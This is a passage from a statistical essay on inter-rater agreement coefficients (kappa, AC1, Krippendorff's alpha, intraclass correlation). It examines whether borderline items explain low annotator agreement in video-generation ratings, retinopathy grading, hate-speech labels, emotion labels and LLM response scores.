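where $q$ is the number of categories. The reasoning is that a rater either knows the right category or guesses, and that only a guess can produce a match by chance. If raters guessed often, their labels would be spread fairly evenly, so Gwet treats lopsided labels as a sign that they seldom guessed. In the 90/10 example, chance agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.18 and the coefficient rises from −0.11 to 0.76. For the legal labels, AC1 would be about 0.83 for faithfulness and 0.92 for correctness.

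In Gwet's simulations, with one category covering 95% of cases and each rater guessing 5% of the time, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa fell short of the true reliability by 33% to 40%, while AC1 was off by less than 1%. But the simulated raters matched AC1's assumptions exactly, labelling each case either correctly or by a coin toss, and a rater who hesitates between a 3 and a 4 does neither. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also shows that AC1 is very close to raw agreement when all the agreement falls in one category, so reporting it adds little. Like Fleiss' kappa, AC1 counts a near miss as a full disagreement.

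Uneven or narrow label use also affects weighted kappa and can keep it from revealing borderline cases. In the earlier example of items clustered around the cut point at 3.5, with 38% disagreement, the labels are all 3s and 4s in equal numbers, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is about 0.25. Quadratically weighted kappa is also about 0.25, because with only two levels in use, every disagreement is the same size. The two statistics therefore don't differ, even though nearly every item is a borderline case.

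### Adding and merging levels

Suppose two raters' impressions of quality follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, and each rater labels the better half of the items good and the rest bad. The chance that both put an item on the same side is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin r$. Chance agreement is one half, so

$$\kappa=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

At $r=0.7$ this is 0.49. If the same raters divide the same items into five equal groups instead, exact matches become rarer.

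| Equally used levels | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Fleiss' kappa halves because five levels have more cut points than two, and weighted kappa rises because five levels preserve more of the two impressions. In *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) found that quadratically weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of levels under a broad range of conditions. Linearly weighted kappa appeared less sensitive to the number of levels.

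Conversely, merging levels can raise kappa. Statistics notes from the University of York compare ratings of 366 people's physical health by their general practitioner and a health visitor. With four levels, from poor to excellent, unweighted kappa was 0.13. Combining "poor" with "fair" raised it to 0.19, and also combining "good" with "excellent" raised it to 0.31.

The notes' conclusion that merging adjoining levels raises kappa holds only for some choices of levels. Combining "fair", "good" and "excellent" and leaving "poor" separate raises raw agreement on the same 366 people from 44% to 91%, but kappa falls to 0.06. Each rater rated very few people "poor", so nearly all of that agreement could be due to chance.

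This is why verbal grades for kappa don't transfer between scales. In 1977, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch suggested calling values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They offered no evidence for the boundaries, but papers still use the words. The two raters whose impressions correlate at 0.7 would have only fair agreement on a five-level scale, but merging the levels into two would make it moderate. Using quadratic weights on the five-level scale would make it substantial.

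### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Real annotation projects often have gaps. One clip gets two ratings and another gets five, and Fleiss' formula requires the same number for each. Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from research on coding the content of texts, accepts incomplete data and lets the analyst choose a distance between levels. It is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average distance between labels on the same item and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole dataset. If all disagreements count as equal, alpha for the original table of five clips is 0.48. That is slightly above Fleiss' kappa, because alpha includes a correction for small samples. With squared distances, alpha is 0.90. An ordinal version bases the distance on how many labels fall between two levels, which avoids assuming that the levels are evenly spaced.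 Two papers can therefore both report "Krippendorff's alpha" for the same ratings and give very different numbers, unless they name the distance they used.

The intraclass correlation treats the labels as measurements and estimates how much of their variance comes from real differences between items:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

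Under certain conditions, the intraclass correlation equals quadratically weighted kappa, as Brenner and Kliebsch note. Unlike kappa, it has a standard version for the average of several ratings, which matters if a reward model will be trained on averages. For the five clips, it is 0.91 for a single rating and 0.98 for the mean of four. Like weighted kappa, it falls when the items are similar, because differences between items then make up less of the variance.

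Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, report both statistics for generated videos that trained annotators scored from 1 to 5. For reasoning quality, which meant whether the video showed the right outcome of an action, ordinal alpha was 0.72 and the intraclass correlation was 0.94. For visual aesthetics the figures were 0.65 and 0.90. The higher figures describe averaged scores, so they don't show that one annotator's label is reliable. If single ratings have a reliability of $r$, the mean of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

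$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

so two ratings would raise 0.72 to 0.84 and four would raise it to 0.91. Reaching 0.94 would take about six. The protocol guaranteed only two ratings per video, or four when annotators disagreed strongly, so either many videos received more than the minimum or the two statistics are not directly comparable here.

Averaging the ratings makes borderline disagreement less harmful, since a clip with two 3s and two 4s gets a 3.5. But neither alpha weighted by the distance between levels nor the intraclass correlation shows how often raters matched exactly. An alpha of 0.72 could come from frequent one-step disagreements or from rarer, larger ones.

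### What a team should report

The full table of label pairs shows what any single coefficient hides. For two raters, it has a row for each level the first rater chose and a column for each level the second chose. With more raters, a team can count every pair of ratings on the same item. The York notes print such a table for the health ratings, with the counts expected by chance beside the observed ones. Grouped by the distance between the two labels, it looks like this:

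| Distance between labels | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 162 | 132 |
| One level apart | 176 | 173 |
| Two or three levels apart | 28 | 61 |

Of the 204 disagreements, 86% are a single step. This is not strong evidence of borderline cases, because the last column shows that two raters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have landed one level apart almost exactly as often, since about half of all the labels were "good" and most of the rest were next to it. Quadratically weighted kappa for this table is 0.35, far below the 0.92 that the cut-point model gives for small noise and evenly spread items. Most of these one-step disagreements probably reflect different impressions of the patients' health. A report that most disagreements are "off by one" should therefore also give the figure expected by chance.

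The table also shows which boundary the disagreements cross, and anyone can calculate all the kappas and AC1 from it. A paper without room for it should at least report raw agreement, chance agreement, unweighted and weighted kappa, and the weights used. The HelpSteer2 team's weighted kappa suits an ordered scale, but without the unweighted figure it is unclear how many disagreements were near misses. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also recommends checking kappa for each category, because the overall kappa can hide poor agreement on one of them.

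Readers also need to know at what stage a team measured agreement. Yu and colleagues calculated kappa on all 8,800 questions before they removed the 1,161 on which the experts disagreed. If they had calculated it afterwards, agreement would have been perfect. Wu and colleagues report reliability after collecting extra ratings for disputed videos. They counted a video as disputed when two annotators' scores differed by more than one level, so a video rated 3 and 4 could keep only those two ratings.

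Sample size matters most for pilot trials, where teams often decide whether a scale is good enough to use. Using simulations, Cicchetti and Fleiss found in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* that the minimum number of items for a valid significance test of weighted kappa ranged from 20 to 100, depending on the number of levels.

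## The low kappa in the VideoScore trials, and what it shows

Lian and colleagues base their claim about borderline items on small pilot trials that the *VideoScore* team ran in 2024, before its main round of annotation. In a later CVPR paper, Lian and colleagues cite Fleiss' kappas below 0.1 from the second trial and write, "We attribute this poor agreement to these boundary inconsistencies." The published agreement figures give this explanation little support, but they are too incomplete to rule it out.

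### How borderline videos could lower kappa

The argument starts from the premise that human preference is continuous. Discrete levels can therefore separate videos of nearly equal quality, and a rater who hesitates between two levels can't record that uncertainty. Lian and colleagues also consider the intermediate levels the most subjective. The cut-point model partly supports them, since an intermediate level has a boundary on both sides and an extreme level has only one. If a generator produces mostly middling videos, many could lie near a boundary, and raters would often disagree on them, which would lower kappa.

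For the premise, Lian and colleagues cite *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which gives a clear example of the boundary problem. An earlier method had divided average image scores from 1 to 5 into five equal intervals, with the line between "fair" and "good" at 3.4. It labeled two well-exposed images, with averages of 3.38 and 3.49, "fair" and "good" respectively, and it also labeled a visibly overexposed image "fair". On three datasets, rounding to a level moved the average score by about 0.3 points.

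But these labels are rounded averages over many raters, so the example shows how rounding changes a score, not how often two raters disagree. The rounded labels still correlated with the original averages at 0.96 to 0.98.

### The two trials

The VideoScore team hired 20 raters, most of them college or graduate students, and trained them with example ratings. To measure agreement, the team then had the raters judge five aspects of each video, with 30 videos in Trial 1 and 100 in Trial 2.

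| | Match ratio, Trial 1 | Kappa, Trial 1 | Alpha, Trial 1 | Match ratio, Trial 2 | Kappa, Trial 2 | Alpha, Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 0.733 | 0.369 | 0.481 | 0.787 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Temporal consistency | 0.706 | 0.414 | 0.453 | 0.699 | 0.562 | 0.579 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.722 | 0.413 | 0.498 | 0.913 | 0.565 | 0.620 |
| Text-to-video alignment | 0.678 | 0.490 | 0.540 | 0.570 | 0.125 | 0.205 |
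| Factual consistency | 0.633 | 0.265 | 0.365 | 0.727 | −0.089 | −0.106 |

In Trial 2, kappa is below 0.1 for only two of the five aspects, visual quality and factual consistency. It is just above 0.1 for text-to-video alignment and about 0.56 for both temporal consistency and dynamic degree (how much the video moves). *VideoScore* describes the kappas and alphas as "around 0.4 or 0.5" and treats this as enough agreement to go ahead. That description is fair for Trial 1 but not for Trial 2.

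All five aspects used the same scale, so having a few fixed levels can't by itself explain why kappa was 0.57 for one aspect and negative for another. Borderline cases could explain the difference if more videos lay near a boundary on some aspects than on others, but the kappas don't provide evidence of where the videos lay.

The scale also had only three levels during the trials: 1 for bad, 2 for average and 3 for good. The team added a 4, for "perfect", after the main annotation. Raters rechecked videos with a 3 on every aspect and raised some scores to 4, and the team gave 4,000 real videos a 4 on every aspect. Lian and colleagues' example of a borderline case, a video between a 3 and a 4, therefore couldn't have come up in either trial.

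The change between the trials is also hard to reconcile with their explanation, because raters matched more often in Trial 2 even though kappa fell. For visual quality, the match ratio rose from 73.3% to 78.7% while kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.09. For factual consistency, the match ratio rose from 63.3% to 72.7% while kappa fell from 0.27 to −0.09. If a larger share of borderline videos had caused these drops in kappa, we would expect the match ratio to have fallen too.

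Some of the movement in kappa may be due to chance. If two people rated each video and their labels were unrelated, kappa would have a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 videos and 0.18 with 30. The true kappa for visual quality in Trial 2 could easily be zero or 0.2.

### The chance agreement behind the low kappas

If the match ratio is raw agreement $P$, rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that the team must have subtracted:

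$$P_e=\frac{P-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

| Implied chance agreement | Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Temporal consistency | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Text-to-video alignment | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Factual consistency | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Chance agreement of 0.77 means that about 87% of the visual quality labels in Trial 2 fell on a single level, compared with about 86% for factual consistency. This is another case of the paradox of high agreement but low kappa. If chance agreement had been the same as in Trial 1, the 78.7% match ratio for visual quality would have given a kappa of 0.50.

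Lopsided labels explain only part of the low kappa. The labels for dynamic degree were at least as lopsided, but kappa there was higher, at 0.565, because raters disagreed in only 9% of cases, compared with 21% for visual quality. The instructions probably helped, since they told raters to look mainly at whether a video was obviously not static. For visual quality, the instructions gave a longer list of possible faults, including blur, dark patches and flickering colours.

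The table's figure of 0.31 for chance agreement on temporal consistency is impossible, because with three levels the pooled chance agreement in Fleiss' formula can't be lower than one third. Rounding is too small to explain the gap. *VideoScore* doesn't define the match ratio or give the number of raters per video. Perhaps a video counted as a match only when all its raters agreed. With three raters and no three-way splits, the implied chance agreement for temporal consistency would then be 0.54, which is possible. The figures for visual quality and factual consistency would also rise, to 0.84 and 0.83, so those labels would be even more lopsided. A looser definition, such as counting scores one level apart as matches, would push the figure for temporal consistency further below one third.

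The reported statistic may also not be Fleiss' kappa, since the paper cites a 1973 article by Fleiss and Cohen about weighted kappa. This is probably just a wrong citation, and Lian and colleagues cite the same article for their own unweighted figures. But if the team did calculate a weighted kappa, this method of calculating chance agreement from the match ratio doesn't work.

### Whether borderline videos can produce these figures

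Suppose a share $f$ of the videos lies exactly on a cut point, so that each rater in effect tosses a coin between two neighbouring levels. Suppose also that the rest are clear cases that every rater puts on the upper of those two levels. This second assumption favours the borderline explanation, because kappa would be higher if the clear cases were spread over both levels. Then

$$P=1-\frac{f}{2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1-f}{2-f}$$

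The reported match ratio of 78.7% for visual quality requires 43% of the videos to lie on the cut point, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The reported kappa of 0.088 requires 90% of them to lie there, which lowers the match ratio to 55%. No value of $f$, the share of videos on the cut point, gives both reported figures. Assuming that a match requires three raters to agree doesn't help, because a match ratio of 78.7% then gives a kappa of 0.42.

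Text-to-video alignment fits much better. Its kappa of 0.125 would require 86% of the videos to lie on a cut point, which predicts a match ratio of 57.1%, and the reported ratio is 57.0%. This is the aspect in Trial 2 most likely to have behaved as Lian and colleagues suggest, although its kappa is slightly too high to be among those they cite. Still, it is hard to believe that 86 of 100 videos lay on a cut point. Raters would produce similar figures if they disagreed about how much of the prompt a video had to show. The fit also disappears if a match required three raters to agree.

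Videos can also be near a cut point without lying on it. If every video's visual quality were about 1.1 units of judgement noise above the same cut point, each rater would mark down about 13.5% of the videos, more or less at random. Raw agreement would be 77% and kappa would be zero. A little variation in quality between the videos would bring both figures close to the reported values. Here nearly every video is borderline in a broad sense, but kappa is low because the videos have hardly any real differences for raters to agree on. Adding more levels or using a continuous slider would not make the videos less similar.

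Differences in strictness could do the same. If one of two raters called every video good and the other marked down 27% of them, they would agree on 73% and kappa would be −0.16, not far from the figures for factual consistency. During the main annotation, the VideoScore team found that several raters were too lenient and corrected them. The paper doesn't show whether the same raters had lowered agreement in the trials.

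### Why the low alpha settles little

Krippendorff's alpha could in principle help, because it can give partial credit for near misses. *VideoScore* doesn't specify the distance measure it used, but it probably used one that accounts for how far apart the ratings are. On complete data, an alpha that treats all disagreements as equal is never lower than Fleiss' kappa. In Trial 2, the reported alpha is lower than kappa for visual quality (0.078 against 0.088) and for factual consistency (−0.106 against −0.089).

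Borderline disagreements are nearly always one step apart, so an alpha that weights disagreements by distance should be well above kappa. For example, if raters used three levels equally and 30% of rater pairs differed, always by one step, kappa would be 0.55 and alpha with squared distances would be about 0.78. Trial 2 shows no gap close to this size, which looks like evidence against one-step disagreement.

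For the two aspects with the lowest kappas, however, the gap between alpha and kappa could not have been large. If the visual quality labels were nearly all 2s and 3s, alpha would equal kappa, apart from the small-sample correction. Even if 87% were 2s, the rest were split equally between 1 and 3, and annotators never disagreed by more than one point, alpha would rise only to about 0.18. With 100 videos, a difference of 0.1 could be due to chance.

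The temporal consistency figures could have been more informative, because kappa is reasonably high and the labels were apparently less concentrated. Alpha was only 0.02 higher than kappa. If raters used all three levels about equally, as the low chance agreement suggests, this small gap means that some of their disagreements must have been between bad and good. But this is the aspect with the impossible chance agreement, and if raters mostly used only two levels, we could learn nothing from the gap.

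### Five levels and much higher agreement

VideoScore2, which shares several authors with VideoScore, moved from three levels to five. In two pilot trials of 30 videos each, alpha was 0.92 and 0.91 for visual quality, 0.83 and 0.78 for text alignment, and 0.83 and 0.81 for physical and common-sense consistency. That last category covers much the same ground as factual consistency, for which VideoScore had reported an alpha of −0.11 on three levels. Five levels have four boundaries instead of two, so agreement should have fallen if boundaries were the main problem.

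This is good evidence that raters can agree well on a five-level scale, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The videos came from more than 20 generators, which the team sorted into four tiers from poor to near-perfect, and each prompt had ten videos spread across the tiers. This variety raises alpha. Annotators also saw all ten videos for a prompt in a row and knew quality would vary, so they could compare them before settling on a score. If the trials also used batches of ten, 30 videos covered only three prompts.

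The high alphas don't mean that borderline disagreement was rare, either. He and colleagues report no kappa or exact match rate, but they do report that all the annotators' scores were within one level of each other on between 80% and 97% of videos. In the cut-point model with evenly spread items, raters can choose different levels a quarter to half of the time and still have squared-distance agreement of 0.78 to 0.92. Borderline noise on a five-level scale with varied videos should produce both frequent near misses and a high alpha.

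A few of the disagreements were larger. In the second trial, six of the 30 videos received text alignment scores at least two levels apart, and six received physical consistency scores that far apart. Small judgement noise around a shared cut point would almost never cause gaps this large.

### Data that would decide the question

Lian and colleagues never asked annotators to use a multi-level scale. Their only agreement test compares pass/fail labels with pairwise comparisons. The appendix covers pairing strategies, model size, losses and annotation guidelines, but includes no agreement test for a scale of three, four or five levels. In it, they also acknowledge that a pass/fail label reduces a continuous range of quality to two values and that, for some qualities, a pass means only that a video cleared a subjective threshold. Pass/fail labels therefore have borderline cases too, when videos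 fall near that threshold.

The question probably can't be answered from the main VideoScore dataset, because most of its videos can have had only one rating. The 20 raters each scored 1,000 to 2,000 videos, giving 20,000 to 40,000 scorings in all, and the dataset contains 33,600 rated videos. *VideoScore* also warns that agreement in the trials may not represent the whole dataset. The dataset's final ratings are balanced on every aspect except dynamic degree, whereas the Trial 2 results imply that ratings for visual quality and factual consistency were bunched.

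Datasets with several ratings per item are more useful. Lian and colleagues cite one such dataset, from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), as an example of high disagreement on a five-level scale. Three annotators rated each image. All three gave the same score for about 25% of the images, and their scores were within one level of each other for about 85%. The cut-point model fits these figures well, predicting 25% and 86% when the images are evenly spread and the judgement noise is 0.53 of a level.

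But noise that large makes borderline images hard to pick out. Two raters would agree 44% of the time on an image exactly at a cut point and 49% on one in the middle of a level. We also can't separate judgement noise from differences in strictness using the published shares.

On other scales, disagreements are harder to attribute to boundaries between levels. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), annotators rated the realism of generated images from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.39, and the highest and lowest scores differed by more than two points for 62.2% of the images. A larger panel will produce wider gaps even if its members are no noisier, so this percentage isn't comparable with the 15% of images on which Liang and colleagues' three annotators were more than a level apart. But annotators who only hesitated between neighbouring levels would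 not produce gaps of that size.

A list of every rater's label for each of the 130 videos in the VideoScore trials would clear up most of the confusion. It would show how a match was defined, how the labels were spread, how large each disagreement was, and whether one or two strict raters were responsible. Testing the borderline explanation directly would also require an estimate of each video's quality that doesn't depend on the disputed labels, for example from many pairwise comparisons by other people. If the explanation is right, disagreement should peak for videos near the cut points and nearly vanish for those in the middle of a level. Having the same raters score some videos twice would then show how much of the remaining disagreement is judgement noise.

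## Where disagreement falls on a scale

Ophthalmologists have run something close to this test. Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of babies born early that can blind them if it isn't treated in time. The decision to treat often depends on "plus disease", which means unusually wide and twisted blood vessels in the retina. The vessels change gradually, but a doctor has to choose one of three grades: normal, pre-plus or plus. This is a short ordered scale with highly trained raters, and researchers can check the grades against other measures of severity.

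### The same order, but different cut points

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues had eight experts grade two sets of retinal photographs, one of 100 images and one of 34. Weighted kappa averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0 to 0.75. The experts matched a reference diagnosis on 80% to 94% of the larger set but only 29% to 79% of the smaller one. Yet when Campbell and colleagues arranged the images from mildest to most severe, each expert's grades showed a consistent bias, as if each had their own cut points.

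The experts' totals also differ too much for judgement noise to explain. They diagnosed plus disease in anywhere from 6 to 29 of the 100 images, a gap of 23, according to the trade magazine Ophthalmology Times. If they had all used the same cut points, their totals would still have differed by chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight totals would average about 11 images at most.

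A difference in strictness of that size can make kappa low by itself. If the strictest and the most lenient expert ranked all 100 images identically, they would still disagree about 23 of them, and Cohen's kappa for plus disease against the other two grades would be only 0.27.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested whether experts agree on the order of severity. Six experts graded the 34 images and also chose the more severe image in pairs. Weighted kappa for the grades averaged 0.27. The team then used the Elo method from chess to turn each expert's comparisons into a ranking. The experts' rankings correlated with one another at 0.84 on average and never below 0.74. On the set of 100 images, where non-experts also took part, the average correlation was 0.97.

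The experts' cut points can't affect these rankings, since strictness cancels out when a rater compares two images. If the experts had perceived severity differently, their rankings would have diverged too.

The contrast between 0.27 and 0.84 still overstates the evidence that experts use different cut points. Kappa and correlation are different statistics, and a grade reflects one judgement of an image, whereas a ranking pools many. With 34 images, each image can appear in up to 33 comparisons, which averages out much of the judgement noise. Noise alone could produce similar figures even if the experts shared their cut points. If two experts' single impressions correlated at only 0.4, weighted kappa would be about 0.3 with three equally common grades, and pooling eight impressions per image would raise the correlation between experts to 0.84.

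The analysis of variance by Campbell and colleagues makes it unlikely that noise was responsible. If it were, knowing which expert graded an image would not help predict the grade, and knowing the image would account for only about a third of the variation. But a model using only the image and the expert accounted for 66% of the variation on the smaller set and 82% on the larger one.

*An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance* (2017) also suggests that graders use different cut points. British ophthalmologists diagnosed plus disease in an average of 14.1 of 42 eye examinations, while ophthalmologists from Australia and New Zealand diagnosed it in an average of 8.5 of the same 42. Individual graders in both groups varied little from one grading to the next, so the two groups probably had different standards.

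### Disagreement near the boundaries

*ROP Variability Across Norway* (The Ophthalmologist, 2026) describes a study of all 15 ophthalmologists in Norway who make their own treatment decisions for retinopathy of prematurity (ROP). They graded 180 images, which an AI system also scored for severity on a nine-level scale. The doctors agreed well on normal eyes and on plus disease but less well in between. As the borderline explanation predicts, they disagreed most about images whose severity score was near a boundary between grades.

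Judgement noise and differences in strictness can both make disagreement peak at a boundary, so the peak alone doesn't show why raters disagree there. Telling the two causes apart requires knowing whether the same raters are always more lenient.

Different cut points don't necessarily explain differences in how patients are treated. One Norwegian region had treated more babies than others, and the Norwegian researchers examined whether this was because its doctors diagnosed plus disease more readily. Doctors at the region's treatment centre tended to diagnose it less readily than the Norwegian reference standard.

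Diagnoses from routine care are harder to interpret. Choi, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in Plus Disease Identified Using a Deep Learning-Based Retinopathy of Prematurity*, calculated an automated severity score from 1 to 9 for 168 eyes that 11 doctors had diagnosed with plus disease. Half of the eyes scored between 5.8 and 8.9, but the lowest scored 1.1. One doctor routinely diagnosed the disease at lower severity than the others, which suggests that this doctor used a lower cut point, although the doctors did not all examine the same babies.

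Some doctors also diagnosed eyes that varied widely in severity. This isn't necessarily noise, since a doctor with a fixed cut point would diagnose every eye above it, from moderate to extreme. A diagnosis at a score of 1.1 is harder to reconcile with any sensible cut point. The doctor may have made a mistake, or may have considered signs that the score leaves out, such as how far the disease had spread.

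Overall disagreement depends on how many eyes are near a boundary between grades. *Evaluating the Feasibility of a Telescreening Program for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2024) reports that in a Danish screening programme, a remote grader and three on-site doctors differed by one grade on about 6% of right eyes and never by two. Weighted kappa was 0.69, which is possible with so few disagreements only if about nine in ten eyes received the same grade, presumably normal. Routine screening seems to turn up few borderline eyes, whereas a test set chosen to cover a range of severity contains many more.

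### Why middle categories attract disagreement

Graders also seem less sure of the middle grade. In *Variability in plus disease diagnosis*, graders assessed single photographs and then series of photographs of the same eyes. Seeing the series led more than half of the graders to change some of their grades, most often in cases of pre-plus disease. Pre-plus may be harder to recognise than the other two grades, but it also lies between them, so graders can revise it either up or down.

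In the cut-point model, raters disagree about twice as often on items in a middle level as on items in an outer one, provided that levels are equally wide, items are evenly spread and noise is small.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a similar pattern in HateXplain, a dataset of online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. The paper breaks down disagreement by majority label for the separate test set.

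| Majority label | Posts | Posts with disagreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 782 | 278 | 35.5% |
| Offensive | 548 | 372 | 67.9% |
| Hateful | 594 | 300 | 50.5% |

Annotators disagree more about offensive posts than about normal or hateful ones. If "offensive" lies between "normal" and "hateful", this is to be expected, because it has two neighbours. The disagreement rate for offensive posts is 1.6 times the combined rate of 42% for the other two labels. This is less than the factor of two that the model gives for small noise, so position alone could account for the excess, which has been taken as a sign that crowdworkers have different thresholds for hate. The rate may be lower for normal posts than for hateful ones because many normal posts are entirely harmless and far from any boundary.

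Muhumuza and colleagues also stress that 42.6% of the disputed test posts received only hateful and offensive labels. If crowdworkers had labelled at random in the proportions shown in the table, about 24% of two-to-one splits would have been between those two labels, so disputes cluster at the boundary between hateful and offensive. But the other 57.4% of disputed posts received at least one "normal" label, so most disputes were about whether a post was harmful at all. The significance test quoted alongside the 42.6% compares the three rates in the table and doesn't test whether disputes cluster at the boundary.

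The crowdworkers also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which helps check for careless reading. On posts disputed between hateful and offensive, the average overlap in highlighted words was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label (1 would mean identical highlights). Misreading therefore probably explains few of these disputes. But someone who hesitates between two labels and picks one arbitrarily would highlight the same words too, so this comparison can't separate judgement noise from different thresholds. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two with three labels per post.

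Looking at each crowdworker's labels across many posts might reveal individual thresholds, since a person with a low threshold for hate would keep choosing the harsher label. The team trained a classifier with a separate output for each of the 106 crowdworkers who had labelled at least 50 training posts, but averaged those outputs before testing the classifier, which hides any such thresholds.

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend a graded harm scale, such as 1 to 5, and expect it to reduce disagreement at the boundary. But adding levels usually makes exact matches between annotators rarer, even though it also makes the typical disagreement smaller.

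### Personal boundaries in emotion and stigma labels

Emotion labels offer more direct evidence that boundaries differ from person to person. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) analysed GoEmotions, in which 82 raters could assign one or more of 27 emotions to a text. Some raters use more labels than others on the same texts, so the researchers first measured that habit. They then checked how much more often each rater paired neighbouring labels, such as anger and annoyance or sadness and grief, than the habit would predict.

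Individual raters combined one pair of emotions more often than expected but kept another pair more separate, so a single strictness value can't describe them. However, these boundaries are between kinds of emotion, and only some of the pairs resemble neighbouring levels of one scale. Some of the variation would arise by chance, and the data don't show whether raters differed in how they understood the emotions or the instructions.

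Öhman and colleagues also studied ordered ratings, using the BRIGHTER dataset, in which between 5 and 30 people rated each of six emotions in 5,655 English texts from 0 (absent) to 3. They measured disagreement about whether an emotion was present with entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and rises as raters split more evenly. Entropy ranged from 0.22 for anger to 0.46 for fear and anxiety. Among raters who did perceive an emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six. The emotions therefore seem to differ mainly in how much raters disagree about the boundary between 0 and 1. Part of this difference may be due to how common each emotion is, since raters have little to disagree about when an emotion is plainly absent from most texts.

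Some apparent disagreement comes from missing judgements rather than from boundaries. In a third dataset, of passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, one of the three annotators assigned an emotion to only 184 of 1,677 passages and left the rest blank. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, this annotator's agreement with one of the others was 0.08 across the whole book but 0.39 on those 184 passages. Most of the blanks were missing judgements, which the first figure counts as disagreement.

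In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) also found that annotators disagreed more about whether stigma was present than about its type. Two psychology professors and two doctoral students judged whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma about mental illness and, if so, which type, such as public stigma or self-stigma. Their exact agreement on whether stigma was present was 66%, with an AC1 of 0.40. On texts that everyone considered stigmatising, AC1 for the type of stigma was 0.82.

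The gap between those figures exaggerates the difference. The higher one comes from a small set of texts that were clear enough for everyone to see stigma in them, while the lower one includes difficult texts that the team deliberately added. Some disputes were also about what the label means, rather than whether a text had enough stigma to qualify. After the early rounds, the team refined its rules for telling texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it. Annotators who differ on that distinction will disagree even when a text is far from borderline.

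### Scores for model outputs

For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) collected ratings that are closer to reward-model data. They had 31 language models respond to 90 Korean prompts, and two of 15 annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The annotators had a rubric, a reference answer worth a 5 and half an hour of training. Their scores matched exactly in 52.2% of cases, differed by one point in 30.7% and differed by more in 17.1%. About 64% of disagreements were by a single point, compared with the 40% expected if both annotators chose among the five scores uniformly at random.

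Borderline responses could explain many of the one-point differences but not most of the larger ones. If quality is evenly spread and annotators use the same cut points, judgement noise of just under half a level gives about 52% exact matches but only about 3% of score pairs two or more levels apart. Differences in annotators' strictness don't explain the larger gaps either if they follow a bell curve, because they then act like extra noise. Son and colleagues suspect carelessness in many of the worst cases, where annotators gave several responses the same score after very brief evaluations or spent more than 1,000 seconds on a single response.

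Agreement was highest for responses with a score of 1 and fell steadily towards 5. If boundaries were the main cause of disagreement, agreement would be similar at 1 and 5, which have one boundary each, and lowest in the middle. Son and colleagues conclude that annotators can agree that a response is poor but often differ about what makes one excellent. Part of the decline could also be due to chance, because annotators would match on 1 more often if they gave many 1s.

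On other tasks, annotators hardly use the middle of the scale. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to judge the questions that peer reviewers ask about research papers. In a pilot phase, annotators scored each question from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding (how closely the question engages with the paper's content). When they had finished a quarter of the work, over 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s. The final annotations used only 0 or 1 for each quality.

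One-step disagreements can't make up most score pairs in data like these. Any two scores one step apart include at least one 2, 3 or 4. Fewer than 15% of ratings were at those levels, so fewer than 30% of score pairs could be one step apart, and probably far fewer were.

Borderline questions may still have existed. The criteria are close to yes-or-no, such as whether a question refers to specific content in the paper, so annotators may have used only the ends of the scale. Two annotators who perceived nearly the same quality could then have given a 1 and a 5. A statistic that weights disagreements by distance would count this as the worst possible mismatch, even though the same small difference in perception could have produced a 3 and a 4 if annotators had used the full scale.

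Son and colleagues don't estimate separate cut points for their annotators, but their data might allow it. Each of about 2,800 responses received two scores, which is roughly 370 scores per annotator. If the annotators' sets of responses overlap enough, a many-facet Rasch model could estimate how strict each annotator was, as it has for ratings of summaries. Repeating the retinopathy experiment would also require comparisons by the same people. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* collected both ratings and comparisons from its annotators, so its data could be used to check whether annotators who give videos different scores still rank them in the same order.

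## Other causes of low agreement on rating scales

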